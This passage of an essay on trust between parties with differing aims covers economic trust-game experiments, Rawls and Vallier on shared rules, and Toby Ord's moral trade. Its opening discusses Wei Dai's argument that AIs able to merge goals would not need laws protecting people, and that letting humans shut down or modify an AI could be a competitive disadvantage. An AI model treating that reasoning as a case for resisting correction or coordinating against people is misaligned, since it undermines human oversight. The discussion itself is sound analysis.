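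Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, because both sides can watch the successor from the start. They might build it at a site that both can inspect, and hand over their assets in small instalments so that neither ever gives much more than the other. This seems plausible if the successor's goals are written in one readable place. It is much less plausible for neural networks, which have no such place. Developers do combine models by averaging their weights, but this does not average the models' goals.

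Dai suggested that if a group of minds could not merge into one successor, each could rewrite itself to pursue the combined function while a trusted third party checked that all of them did so. Groups formed this way might keep combining until only two were left. Dai saw that no one would then remain to act as the third party.

### Why merging might spread, and whom it leaves out

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) replies in part to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared people in a future full of powerful robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees need the locals to respect property, but not to share their values. Hanson thought that robots would respect property if they kept the peace with people under the same laws that they used among themselves. Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so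 people could not count on being protected by shared laws.

The other conclusion was that safety methods might make AIs less competitive even if they did not affect how capable each one was. If AIs that coordinate well outdo those that don't, anything that prevents an AI from merging puts it at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

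Both conclusions assume that powerful AIs will have goals that can be separated from the rest of the system and combined. The ability to coordinate will also presumably improve gradually, which would give laws time to adapt. A group whose members give freely to each other attracts outsiders who want to receive without giving, so merging benefits only agents that can keep such outsiders out, which requires knowing what others really want.

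### Identical values without trust

In a later online exchange with Dai, Ngo argued that sharing values is different from trusting each other. He gave the example of a country whose citizens all hate their dictator but cannot act together to remove him. Dai replied that these citizens do not share values in the relevant sense, because each would prefer that somebody else took the risks. On Dai's definition, even two identical robots have different values if each wants the same ball for itself. Dai was thinking of AIs with the same prior beliefs and the same utility function over states of the whole world.

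Ngo agreed that the dictatorship was only the closest real example. But he argued that the problem would remain under Dai's definition, because agents may not be certain that they have the same values. An agent that is unsure will prefer to hold resources itself.

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which 10 units sent become 30 for the receiver, shows how this can happen. Suppose both agents have the same goal, and money serves it equally well whoever holds it. But each thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the other shares its goal, and places no value on money held by an agent that doesn't. If both send, for example, each agent values the result at 39, counting its own 30 units in full and the other's 30 as 9.

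| Expected value to one agent | The other sends | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| It sends | 39 | 12 |
| It keeps | 40 | 13 |

Each does better by keeping its money, whatever the other does. So both keep it, and their common goal receives 20 units instead of a possible 60. Sending the money is worthwhile only if the chance that the other shares the goal is above one third.

That threshold is lower than the two thirds in the trust game, because a partner that shares your goal doesn't need to return anything. This also makes it very profitable to pretend to share someone's goal. A cheat in the trust game has to promise to pay back 15 units, but a false ally can keep all 30 without arousing suspicion. So a claim to have the same values needs at least as much evidence as a promise to pay.

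Different beliefs can also divide agents. The two charities that disagree about publishing dangerous research might both want only to save lives, and differ only about whether publication would do so. Each could then have a reason to mislead the other to serve their shared goal. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once their current opinions are common knowledge. Dai's requirement that the agents have the same prior therefore deals with this problem in principle, but real organisations seldom meet it.

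Ngo also doubted that just any shared values would help. People in honour cultures shared many values but often saw unfamiliar kinds of cooperation as weakness.

### The honesty box

In some small towns, farmers leave eggs or vegetables by the road with a box for the money. Ngo used these honesty boxes as an example of trust between people who have no common goal but agree that one ought to pay. The same kind of value could help the citizens under the dictator. If each of them cared about being honest, they would say what they thought of him and would soon learn that they all agreed. They would not need to appoint a leader, whom the dictator could bribe or impersonate.

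Dai thought standard game theory could explain the honesty box without a new concept. Someone might be watching, and a thief caught in a small town would lose a lot of standing over a few eggs. Suppose the eggs cost £3, the chance of being seen is 1 in 50, and the loss of reputation would be worth £500 to the thief. Stealing then costs £10 on average, so it is better to pay the £3.

Dai admitted that this does not explain everything, since people might pay even if everyone else were away on holiday. They may rely on a "cached" rule that usually serves them well, because nobody can work out the best strategy on every occasion. But Dai doubted that such habits would matter much when the stakes are large. On the figures above, reputation would not stop a theft worth more than £10, and someone who noticed an unguarded fortune would have strong reason to reconsider the rule.

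Ngo replied that "cached" misdescribes where these values come from, because people's groups instil honesty in them, much as developers train an AI by rewarding some of its actions. People do not calculate that honesty benefits them and then save the result. What Dai considered a minor exception to game theory suggested to Ngo that the theory starts in the wrong place, because it derives what agents do from the outcomes they want.

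The honesty box doesn't show which account is right, because both predict that people will pay when somebody may be looking. Neither side has a finished theory. Ngo says he has yet to formally define the kind of group he has in mind. Dai proposed updateless decision theory partly to explain how advanced agents with different values could coordinate, and admits that after many years it still has no good explanation.

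### Honesty with a price and honesty without one

If the second agent in the trust game minds breaking its word as much as losing 20 units, it will keep its word when cheating would gain it only 15, even in the last deal of a series or when nobody could discover the breach. But it would cheat in a deal ten times the size, where it would gain 150 units. Dai's doubt about large stakes is therefore correct for any agent that would break its word for a large enough gain.

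Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that some institutions work only because people refuse to put a price on their commitments. Nobody can trust a leader whose integrity can be bought. Legal systems punish criminals even when the punishment costs society far more than the crime did, and Britain defended the Falklands although a cost-benefit analysis could not have justified it. These commitments deter people because they hold even when they become expensive. Ngo also mentions that Dai once declined, for moral reasons, to invest in the AI company Anthropic and missed a return of more than 400 times the investment. Ngo respects the decision but does not know whether Dai should have thought more like an economist.

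So some people do stick to a principle even when they lose a great deal by it. Anyone deciding whether to trust them still has to recognise them beforehand, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to recognise each other, and a cheat will claim to be principled too. An organisation dealing with another's AI agent would need to know that the developer had trained the agent to be honest, and that the agent would stay honest at stakes higher than any the developer had tested.

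Unconditional honesty also has a drawback, because an agent that never breaks a promise will keep one that has turned out to be terrible. Suppose the two charities agree to give each other 30 days' notice before they publish anything. The charity that favours openness then discovers a treatment that could save hundreds of lives during the notice period. It now has a reason to break the agreement that comes from its values rather than from greed. If it would make an exception to save hundreds of lives, the cautious charity needs to know that, and what other exceptions it might make.

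### Truces and shared principles

Political philosophers have long thought about this problem because most societies contain people with incompatible religions and moral views. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how such people could live under common rules for generations and distinguished two kinds of agreement.

Rawls called the first a modus vivendi. It resembles a treaty between two states with opposed aims, drafted so that neither gains by breaking it. Each remains ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. His historical example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

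In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, each group thinks the rules are right, for reasons from its own moral or religious outlook. Some believers support religious freedom because they think faith is worthless unless people come to it freely. A follower of John Stuart Mill supports it because he or she thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls's test was whether each group would keep supporting the rules if it became dominant.

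By that test, two organisations that deal honestly only because they want each other's business have a modus vivendi. Dai's merged AIs pass only trivially, because no separate party is left that could become dominant. Ngo describes something closer to an overlapping consensus, since people keep their different ends and agree on how to treat each other. But Rawls's consensus goes beyond honesty and promise-keeping to cover basic rights and a society's main institutions.

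It is hard to tell from outside which kind of agreement one is in, because while neither side can win, people who believe in toleration act much like people who are waiting for a chance to win. Rawls thought a truce could still develop into something better. Groups that first accept a constitution only to avoid civil war may come to value it for itself, and may trust each other more as they see others keep to it. But this takes time and requires values that can change through living under the rules, so an agent with fixed goals could obey the same constitution for a century without becoming more attached to it.

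### Trust among people who disagree about morality

In *Trust in a Polarized Age* (2020), the philosopher Kevin Vallier applies this line of thought to trust itself. He argues that Americans could rebuild trust in each other by strengthening liberal democratic institutions, including fair procedures, markets and freedom of association. He wants institutions that can be publicly justified. According to a review from the Independent Institute, this means that all people and groups could rationally agree to them for their own moral reasons, without propaganda, manipulation or threats.

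People do not all need the same reasons to keep a rule. If you have a moral reason to keep it, I can expect you to do so when I am not watching, even if I think your reason is mistaken. A secret police force can also make people's behaviour predictable, but it gives them no reason to behave well once the police have gone. Vallier's condition therefore answers the question that a modus vivendi leaves open, at least for people who act on their moral reasons.

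The evidence that such institutions produce trust between citizens is limited. In *Social and Political Trust*, Vallier (2019) reviewed the empirical research and distinguished social trust, which people place in other members of their society, from political trust, which they place in its government and institutions. He concluded that liberal-democratic market institutions play a large role in sustaining political trust but only a modest one in sustaining social trust, which he considers more important. He also thinks that institutions and trust support each other, which makes it difficult to say how much of a country's trust its institutions created. And since all the countries with these institutions have courts and police, we can learn little from them about whether people would keep publicly justified rules without an enforcer.

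Kukathas (2023), in *'Kevin Vallier' Trust in a Polarized Age*, objects that Vallier may have misjudged why people are divided. Vallier offers a version of liberalism that "moderately idealized" people would be more likely to endorse, meaning roughly people as they would be if they reasoned better and knew more. Kukathas suspects that polarisation comes from resentment over changed social conditions and from the alienation of people who dislike the liberal story. If so, showing these people that they have good reason to accept the rules may not move them at all. A trustor has to predict what the other party will do, and what that party would do if it reasoned better is at most a rough guide.

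The two charities can reduce the problem by writing a better rule. A flat 30-day delay gives the charity that favours openness a moral reason to break its word whenever it finds an urgent treatment. If the agreement let it release treatments immediately and delayed only findings that could help a poisoner, that charity would have to choose between its promise and its values much less often. The cautious charity would give up very little protection, as long as the two could agree on which findings were dangerous.

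## Whether people trust beyond what their incentives explain

Since the 1990s, economists have run laboratory experiments with tens of thousands of people in which one person can hand money to a stranger who can keep it unseen and will never meet them again. If trust is only a judgement about the other party's interests, nobody should hand over any money. If people also respond to goodwill, commitments or rules of conduct, some will hand it over, and some of the strangers will give part of it back.

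### Ten dollars and an anonymous partner

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran the original experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They gave each participant ten $1 bills. People in one room could send any number of their bills to an anonymous partner in another room, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner could return any amount. Each pair played only once, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which choice. Participants therefore had no reputation to protect, and no contract or threat of punishment enforced repayment.

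Backward induction predicts that selfish senders will send nothing. But according to *Reciprocal Motives*, 28 of the 32 senders sent more than $1, and only 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, gives the averages as $5.16 sent and $4.66 returned, or about 90 cents back for each dollar sent. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders have also lost money on average in many later experiments, so sending would repeatedly have been a bad investment if profit were their only aim.

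*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders gave their partners half their money, and the partners returned 37 per cent of the amount they received after the experimenter multiplied it. When the experimenter triples the money, a sender breaks even on a return of one third, so senders roughly broke even across all these games. Hiding choices from the experimenters made no significant difference, which suggests that people don't send money merely to impress them. People sent less to a simulated partner than to a real one.

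The averages depend a good deal on how experimenters run the game. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version covering 84 experiments, found that differences in procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in sending and 30 per cent in returning. The half that people send on average is therefore a poor guide to what they would do in another setting.

### Separating trust from generosity

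A sender may just like giving a stranger three dollars at a cost of one. Cox separated this motive from trust by running three games with different people at the University of Arizona, each with 30 or 32 pairs. One was the ordinary trust game. In another, the partners could not return anything, so a sender's only reason to send money was generosity. In the last, nobody sent anything. Instead, the experimenters gave the partners the same amounts that trustees in the ordinary game had received, and the partners could give some of the money to the other person in their pair.

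Senders gave $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 when recipients could not return anything, so about three fifths of the money they sent did not depend on hope of a return. Trustees returned $4.94 in the ordinary game, whereas people who received the same money without having been trusted gave away $2.06.

Even mild generosity can greatly lower the probability of payment an agent needs before it trusts. Suppose that the first agent in the two-organisation example values each unit its partner holds at a fifth of a unit of its own. If the partner betrays it, the agent loses 10 units but the partner gains 30, which the agent counts as 6, so its loss is only 4. If the partner pays, the agent gains 5 units and counts the partner's 15 as another 3, for a total gain of 8. By Coleman's rule, the probability of payment then has to exceed 4/12, or one third, instead of two thirds. The trustor's goodwill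 can do as much to start an exchange as the trustee's goodwill, which Baier and Jones were concerned with.

Jones and Pettit both thought that openly counting on people can give them a reason to do their part. Cox's last game removes that reason and leaves the money the same, so the $2.88 difference between $4.94 and $2.06 would be the effect of being trusted. But the evidence for this effect was weak from the start. One of Cox's statistical tests found a clear difference, another found a borderline one, and a third found none.

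Later experiments have not confirmed that being trusted leads people to give more. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the three games with people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Senders again gave more when a return was possible, but trustees did not reliably give more when somebody had trusted them. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same pattern among Americans recruited online. These results make it unwise to count on trust producing trustworthiness when the parties are anonymous and have not communicated, though they do not prove that being trusted has no effect.

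Generosity among senders is much better established. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, had 7,236 people play a trust game, using nationally representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who expected larger returns sent more, but the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave in a separate game where the recipient could return nothing.

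### Risking money on a person or on a coin

Coleman compared a trustor to a gambler, which implies that a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome is equally attractive whether it comes from a person or a roulette wheel. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). Participants could accept a safe 10 points each for themselves and a partner, or take a risk that gave both 15 if it went well, but gave the participant 8 and the partner 22 if it went badly. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take the risk.

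A gambler who cared only about points would take the risk if the chance of a good outcome were above 2/7, or 29 per cent. People asked for about 32 per cent on average when a random device decided the outcome for both players, but 54 per cent when the partner decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion. For 54 per cent to be the break-even point, a betrayal would have to feel like losing nearly 6 points instead of 2. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States were also generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

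This fits Holton's idea that trusting people includes being ready to feel betrayed by them. It would also mean that strangers make fewer deals than they would if they cared only about the money.

A group of psychologists has repeatedly found the reverse. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a simpler game. Participants could keep $5 or give it to a partner, in which case it became $20 and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. Giving breaks even on average if the partner repays half the time. In two studies, participants estimated the chance of repayment at 45 and 59 per cent on average, but said they would need at least a 62 and 75 per cent chance of winning to gamble the same money on a lottery. Based on each person's estimate and appetite for risk, only 30 per cent should have trusted their partner, but 64 per cent did in one study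 and 56 per cent in the other.

Between 79 and 90 per cent of the partners chose to return the money, far more than people had expected, so most of those who handed money over would have gained. People were too cynical about strangers, yet they acted as if they had more faith in them than they did.

In another of these experiments, some partners had to flip a coin to decide whether to return the money, which removed any possibility of betrayal and slightly improved the odds. The proportion of people who handed over their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent, although fear of betrayal should have made it rise. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two further laboratory studies with 841 participants, who were more willing to risk money on a person in a trust game than on a lottery, even though they thought the odds were equally good. Neither study found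 any sign of betrayal aversion.

Dunning and colleagues think good manners explain this. People feel uncomfortable refusing to hand over the $5 because refusing implies that their partner is dishonest. Differences in how tense or guilty people felt about refusing explained 13 per cent of the variation in whether they trusted, compared with 9 per cent for their expectations and 0.3 per cent for their tolerance of risk. Of those who handed over the money, 41 per cent said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, but only 18 per cent had such doubts about whether they *should*.

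The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they asked people different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked for a minimum probability, which sets a standard for trustees in general and so insults no one individually. Dunning and colleagues asked people to accept or turn down one partner. If people trust largely out of politeness, politeness should matter more in Dunning and colleagues' experiments. Other differences between the games could also explain the disagreement, so it is too early to say that betrayal aversion does not exist.

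Seemingly small changes to a game can greatly affect how much people trust each other. In two unpublished studies, Dunning and colleagues compared a trust game with a version in which both players chose at the same time, for the same payoffs. Trust fell from 63 to 31 per cent in one study and from 56 to 36 per cent in the other. Participants expected a little less of their partners in the simultaneous version, but this explained only some of the fall. In pilot studies, people said the simultaneous game was like poker or chess, while the trust game reminded them of doing someone a favour.

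If politeness explains these results, many people who hand over their $5 do not trust their partner in the usual sense, since they think the partner will probably keep the money. A trust game records only what people do, and they may hand over money because they expect their partner to return some, because they want to be generous, or because they don't want to offend. Under both the interest view and the goodwill view, only that expectation is trust.

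### Why people keep promises to strangers

Promises between people work better than backward induction suggests. In the experiment Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), a trustor could either take $5 for each player or rely on the trustee. A selfish trustee took $14 and left the trustor nothing, while a cooperative one took $10 and gave the trustor a five-in-six chance of $12. A trustor who got nothing therefore could not be sure that the trustee had cheated.

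When trustees could not send messages, 56 per cent of trustors relied on their partner and 44 per cent of trustees cooperated. Cooperation was worth $10 to the trustor on average, and trustors needed a 50 per cent chance of it to break even, so trusting lost them money on average. When trustees could first send a written message, many promised to cooperate. Cooperation among trustees rose to 67 per cent, which made trusting profitable, and 74 per cent of trustors relied on their partner.

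Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that trustees feel guilty about disappointing expectations they have raised. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg separated the effect of the expectation from the effect of the promise itself. After the players in a similar game had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave some trustees a new partner, who did not know about the switch and might be expecting cooperation because of someone else's promise. About three quarters of trustees kept a promise they had made themselves. Little more than half cooperated when someone else had made the promise, even though the partner's expectations were just as high.

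Hawley's account predicts this result, because it defines trustworthiness as keeping one's commitments. An account based on concern for the other person's hopes would have predicted more cooperation with the new partners. The finding is useful for parties with little goodwill towards each other, since it implies that someone can feel bound by a promise without caring very much about the person they made it to.

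### What a visible record adds

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels compared three small markets in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (2004). In each of 30 rounds, a buyer with 35 points could keep them or pay them to a seller. If the seller then shipped the goods, both ended the round with 50 points, but otherwise the seller ended with 70 and the buyer with none. Buying could gain the buyer 15 points or lose 35, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of delivery was above 70 per cent.

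In one market, buyers dealt with a different seller each time and knew nothing about that seller. In the second, they also dealt with strangers but could see whether each seller had shipped in the past. In the third, each buyer dealt with the same seller throughout.

| Setting | Chance of cooperation needed to break even | Trustees who cooperated | Trustors who trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, no messages | 50% | 44% | 56% |
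| Single game, trustee can send a message | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| Market of strangers, no records | 70% | 39% | 37% |
| Market of strangers, visible records | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| Market with fixed partners | 70% | 87% | 83% |

Records almost doubled the rate at which sellers shipped, bringing it just above the break-even point. They still raised it less than lasting relationships did, even though a seller's future business depended on honesty in both markets. Bolton and colleagues point out that a buyer who risks buying from an unknown seller produces information that mostly benefits other buyers. With a fixed partner, the buyer who took the risk gets the benefit.

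When someone's promises conflict with their past behaviour, people tend to give more weight to the behaviour. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* cites several experiments in which past behaviour influenced trustors more than unenforceable promises did, and its own results confirm this.

Telling people how others have behaved builds trust less reliably. Berg and colleagues showed a new group of participants the results of their first experiment. According to Cox, average returns rose from $4.66 to $6.46, although senders sent only 20 cents more. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* repeated and extended this treatment and found weaker and more mixed patterns.

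### Whether control drives out goodwill

A partner who was going to do more than the minimum might resent being checked and do only the minimum. People who want verification to replace trust usually overlook this risk. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested for it in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one player, the agent, 120 points and the other, the principal, none. Each point the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could require a small minimum contribution.

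When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and 12 if the principal imposed it. When it was 10, they gave 23 and 17.5. When it was 20, there was no clear difference. So a principal who imposed the 5-point minimum guaranteed those 5 points but received about 13 fewer on average. Most principals seemed to anticipate this, since about seven in ten left the agent free when the minimum was 5 or 10.

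Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiments with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants, in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). Some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the losses were usually smaller than what the principal gained by ruling out the lowest contributions. The results mostly contradicted the original ones.

In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach ran a trust game in which the money a sender gave a trustee was tripled, and the trustee chose how much to return. Some senders could threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the sender asked. Trustees returned about 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fine was possible, 30 per cent when the sender threatened one, and about 48 per cent when the sender could have threatened one but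 chose not to. Fehr and Rockenbach inferred that trustees were rewarding trust and punishing distrust.

Daniel Houser, Erte Xiao and colleagues questioned this in *When Punishment Fails* (2008) by having a random device impose the threat in some games. Trustees had no reason to take offence at a random threat, but they responded to it as they did to one the sender had chosen. Most returned what the sender asked for if it was small compared with the fine, but returned nothing and paid the fine if it was large.

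The fine probably failed because it was too small. A trustee who saves 15 units by keeping everything will pay a fine of 4. James's condition for an enforceable contract would have predicted this failure, but it does not explain why people return more with no threat than with a weak one. A fine seems to encourage them to compare costs when they would otherwise have thought about what was fair.

This supports checks that protect much of what is at risk. With 8 of its 10 units protected, the first agent needs only a 29 per cent chance that the other will deal honestly, instead of 67 per cent. Even if resentment at being checked cut the actual chance from 60 to 40 per cent, the agent should go ahead with a deal it would have refused without the check. A check that protected only 1 unit would leave the required chance at about 64 per cent, and a slight loss of goodwill could easily outweigh that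 small benefit.

### Trust when interests conflict more sharply

Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 results from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games to test whether trust matters more when the parties' interests conflict more. They left out trust games because only one side has to trust and the players move in turn.

People's expectations of a particular partner in a particular game predicted their cooperation much better than their general trust in others did. People who expected their partners to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves (a correlation of 0.58). People who said that they trusted others in general were only slightly more cooperative (a correlation of 0.26).

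The 0.58 correlation is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the interest view. A player who cares only about money should defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, whatever they expect of their partner, yet the correlation was as strong in one-off games as in repeated ones. Many people apparently want to cooperate if others do too.

Balliet and Van Lange measured conflict as what each player gains when both cooperate rather than both defect, divided by the gap between a player's best and worst possible outcomes. A lower figure means a sharper conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where 10 units sent become 30, the figure is (30 − 10)/(40 − 0), or 0.5. If the 10 units became only 20, it would be (20 − 10)/(30 − 0), or 0.33. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.45 in the 18 studies at 0.5 and 0.65 in the 31 studies at 0.33. The correlation was still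 stronger under sharper conflict after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for the year of the study, the number of rounds and several other differences. They found no significant effect of conflict on the correlation between people's general tendency to trust and cooperation, but they had only 25 studies to test this.

These correlations do not show that trust causes cooperation. People who intend to cheat may assume that others do too, or may say so afterwards to excuse themselves. Excuses are probably not the main explanation, because the correlation was about the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. But asking beforehand does not rule out projection, since people can already have decided what to do and assume their partner will do the same. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues,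 2018) found that people who care about others' outcomes expect more cooperation, and that this accounts for part of their greater willingness to cooperate. Even people who mainly wanted to do well for themselves cooperated more when they expected their partner to cooperate.

### What the competing views can explain

The interest view works best when people have future dealings to protect. It predicts that sellers will ship more often when buyers can see their records, and more often still when they keep the same partner. Its defenders can also attribute some of the kindness in one-off games to habit, as Dai did with the honesty box, and a one-off game can hardly refute that. But if people act from habit, they do not work out their interests afresh each time, so a trustor who predicts their conduct from the immediate payoffs will often be wrong.

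Goodwill explains why trustees return money when nobody will make them, and the experiments have found plenty of it. They give less support to the idea that being trusted brings out goodwill. The desire for a good opinion, which Pettit emphasised, does seem to play some part. Dunning and colleagues report that making the trustor's choice private did not reduce trust, but that partners were then less likely to honour it. The evidence for commitment is stronger, since people keep their promises even when a breach would be hard to detect. If people hand over money because refusing would be rude, that gives some support to the view that trust needs shared rules of conduct, though such a rule protects a trustor only if the trustee follows one as well.

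This evidence comes mostly from small sums. When Dunning and colleagues asked participants why they had given money to someone they expected to keep it, the most common answer was "It's only $5". Yet some of the same people had refused to bet $5 on a lottery, so the sum was not trivial to them. A person may accept losing $5 to avoid giving offence and still refuse to lend a stranger a month's wages. Likewise, a trustee who gives up $4 to keep a promise shows only that keeping it was worth at least $4 to them.

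Students make up many of the samples, and *Trust games* reports that they return less than other people do. Kovacs and colleagues used representative samples, and their results suggest that senders, at least, are generous outside universities too. Nearly all the participants in these studies were also deciding for themselves with money they had just been given, whereas a negotiator risks somebody else's. Balliet and Van Lange found a weaker link between expectations and cooperation when groups faced each other (0.43) than when individuals did (0.60). Dunning and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who discussed the decision in a group trusted less than people who decided alone. Two organisations that answer to committees may therefore trust each other less readily than two students would.

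## Whether trust can hold between parties whose values conflict

Most of the strangers in those experiments wanted the same thing, money, and had no reason to think each other's aims were wrong. People who think each other's aims are wrong may find it harder to trust each other, but their disagreement can also give them something to trade.

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poorest people and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Paul loses a little convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to people he thinks need it. Victoria gives up a little money and roughly doubles what she does for animals. Both think the deal makes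 the world better, though neither has changed their moral views.

Ord calls this a moral trade, meaning a trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ.

### Two donors who cancel each other out

Moral trade can work even when people want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher work at the same company. She is about to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and he is about to give $1,000 to one supporting it. An onlooker notes that the gifts will cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher both admire the aid charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

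Suppose Rebecca thinks a dollar for gun control does as much harm as a dollar for gun rights does good, and values a dollar for Oxfam as much as 25 cents for gun rights. The table shows what she risks, with each outcome measured in dollars for gun rights.

| Value to Rebecca | Christopher gives to Oxfam | Christopher gives to gun control |
|---|---|---|
| She gives to Oxfam | 500 | −750 |
| She gives to gun rights | 1,250 | 0 |

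The deal is worth 500 to her, compared with 0 if both stick to their original plans. But whatever Christopher does, secretly giving to gun rights is worth 750 more to her than keeping the deal. If he values Oxfam as she does, he has the same temptation, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither would gain any money by cheating.

The deal can work even if the original gifts don't cancel exactly. If Rebecca thought her side spent money twice as well as the other, she would value the two gifts together at 500 rather than 0. Ord calculates that she should then accept the deal if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for gun rights.

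### Factual and counterfactual trust

Ord uses "factual trust" for confidence that the other party will do as agreed. This trust is harder to establish in moral trades than in a shop, because the buyer is seldom present when the other side delivers. Victoria, for example, cannot watch Paul eat every meal. She could check on him now and then, or both could put money in escrow. No court would order Paul to keep to the agreed diet, but he could still lose his deposit if he broke the agreement.

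Donors can solve this problem more easily by giving through an intermediary. A website called Repledge, set up before the 2012 American presidential election, was meant to collect donations for both parties, match them against each other and send the matched money to charities. It never carried out a trade. Ord presumes that legal doubts stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether it was lawful. According to a later account, the cause was a lack of funds.

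Ord thinks factual trust is a particular problem with partners who judge actions only by their results. If Christopher believes that donating $1,000 to gun control would save lives, and that nobody would find out he had broken the deal, he may conclude that he ought to break it. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise whatever the consequences is a safer partner.

Moral trades also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Suppose Christopher had always meant to give his $1,000 to Oxfam and only claimed to support the gun control charity. Rebecca would have had an outcome worth 1,250 to her without the deal, and with it she has 500. She loses the same 750 that she would have lost if he had promised to pay Oxfam and then paid the gun control charity, because in both cases the deal redirected her money but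 not his.

By Coleman's rule, Rebecca should agree only if there is a better than 60 per cent chance (750/1,250) that the deal will redirect Christopher's money. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that he will pay Oxfam, and 70 per cent sure that he would otherwise have backed gun control. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 56 per cent, and she should refuse. Paying through a site like Repledge would remove the doubt about whether he will pay and raise the chance to 70 per cent, but no receipt can show what he would have done without the deal.

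Even Christopher may not know what he would have done without the deal. Ord remarks that Paul might be fairly sure he wouldn't have become a vegetarian this year, but can hardly be sure about later years. Repeating a deal gives both sides a reason to keep it, but the longer it runs, the harder it is to say what either side would have done without it.

Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, because a greengrocer would not have given you the vegetables for nothing. A friend might have given them to you anyway, because friends already want each other to be happy. So counterfactual trust can be harder to establish between parties with similar values than between parties with opposed ones. Rebecca has better reason to believe that a lifelong gun control campaigner would have funded the campaign than that a colleague with no strong views would have.

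### Paying people to stop

If people will pay to prevent something, others have a reason to threaten it. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post written after hearing Ord present the idea, gives the example of a neighbour who proposes to add a storey that would block your sea view. Suppose the extension is worth $10,000 to the neighbour and the view is worth $15,000 to you. You would both benefit if you paid the neighbour $12,000 not to build. But if the neighbour never wanted the extension, you have paid $12,000 for nothing, and other neighbours may soon threaten to build extensions they don't want either.

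The post suggests this is why many such payments count as extortion, even though some would leave both sides better off. The same could happen to Victoria, since in a busy market for vegetarianism some people might eat meat only to sell a promise to stop. People could also exaggerate how strongly they hold their convictions, because they can ask more for a concession that seems to hurt them more.

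Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they thought did harm. This seems too optimistic. As with ransoms, each payment may be worth making on its own while the practice as a whole encourages more threats, and a single buyer has little reason to consider the effect on everyone else.

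The proposed remedies mostly supply better evidence about what people would have done without the deal. Ord suggests keeping deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with friends or people of known moral character. A long record also helps, since someone who has given $1,000 to gun control every year for ten years would probably have given again, and few people would spend $10,000 to fake a conviction for one deal. For large deals, an independent assessor could estimate what each side would otherwise have done. Carbon offset schemes already use such assessors, because a buyer needs to know that the forest's owner would otherwise have cut down the trees.

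### What Americans say about such deals

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc tests whether people would accept a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. The paper reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans in 2024. In the first, respondents imagined that they had $100 to give to their own side's cause and that a stranger meant to give $100 to the opposite one. They could agree that both would instead give to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. The share who agreed was 86 per cent when the donations had been meant for political parties and 73 per cent when they had been meant for groups supporting or opposing abortion rights.

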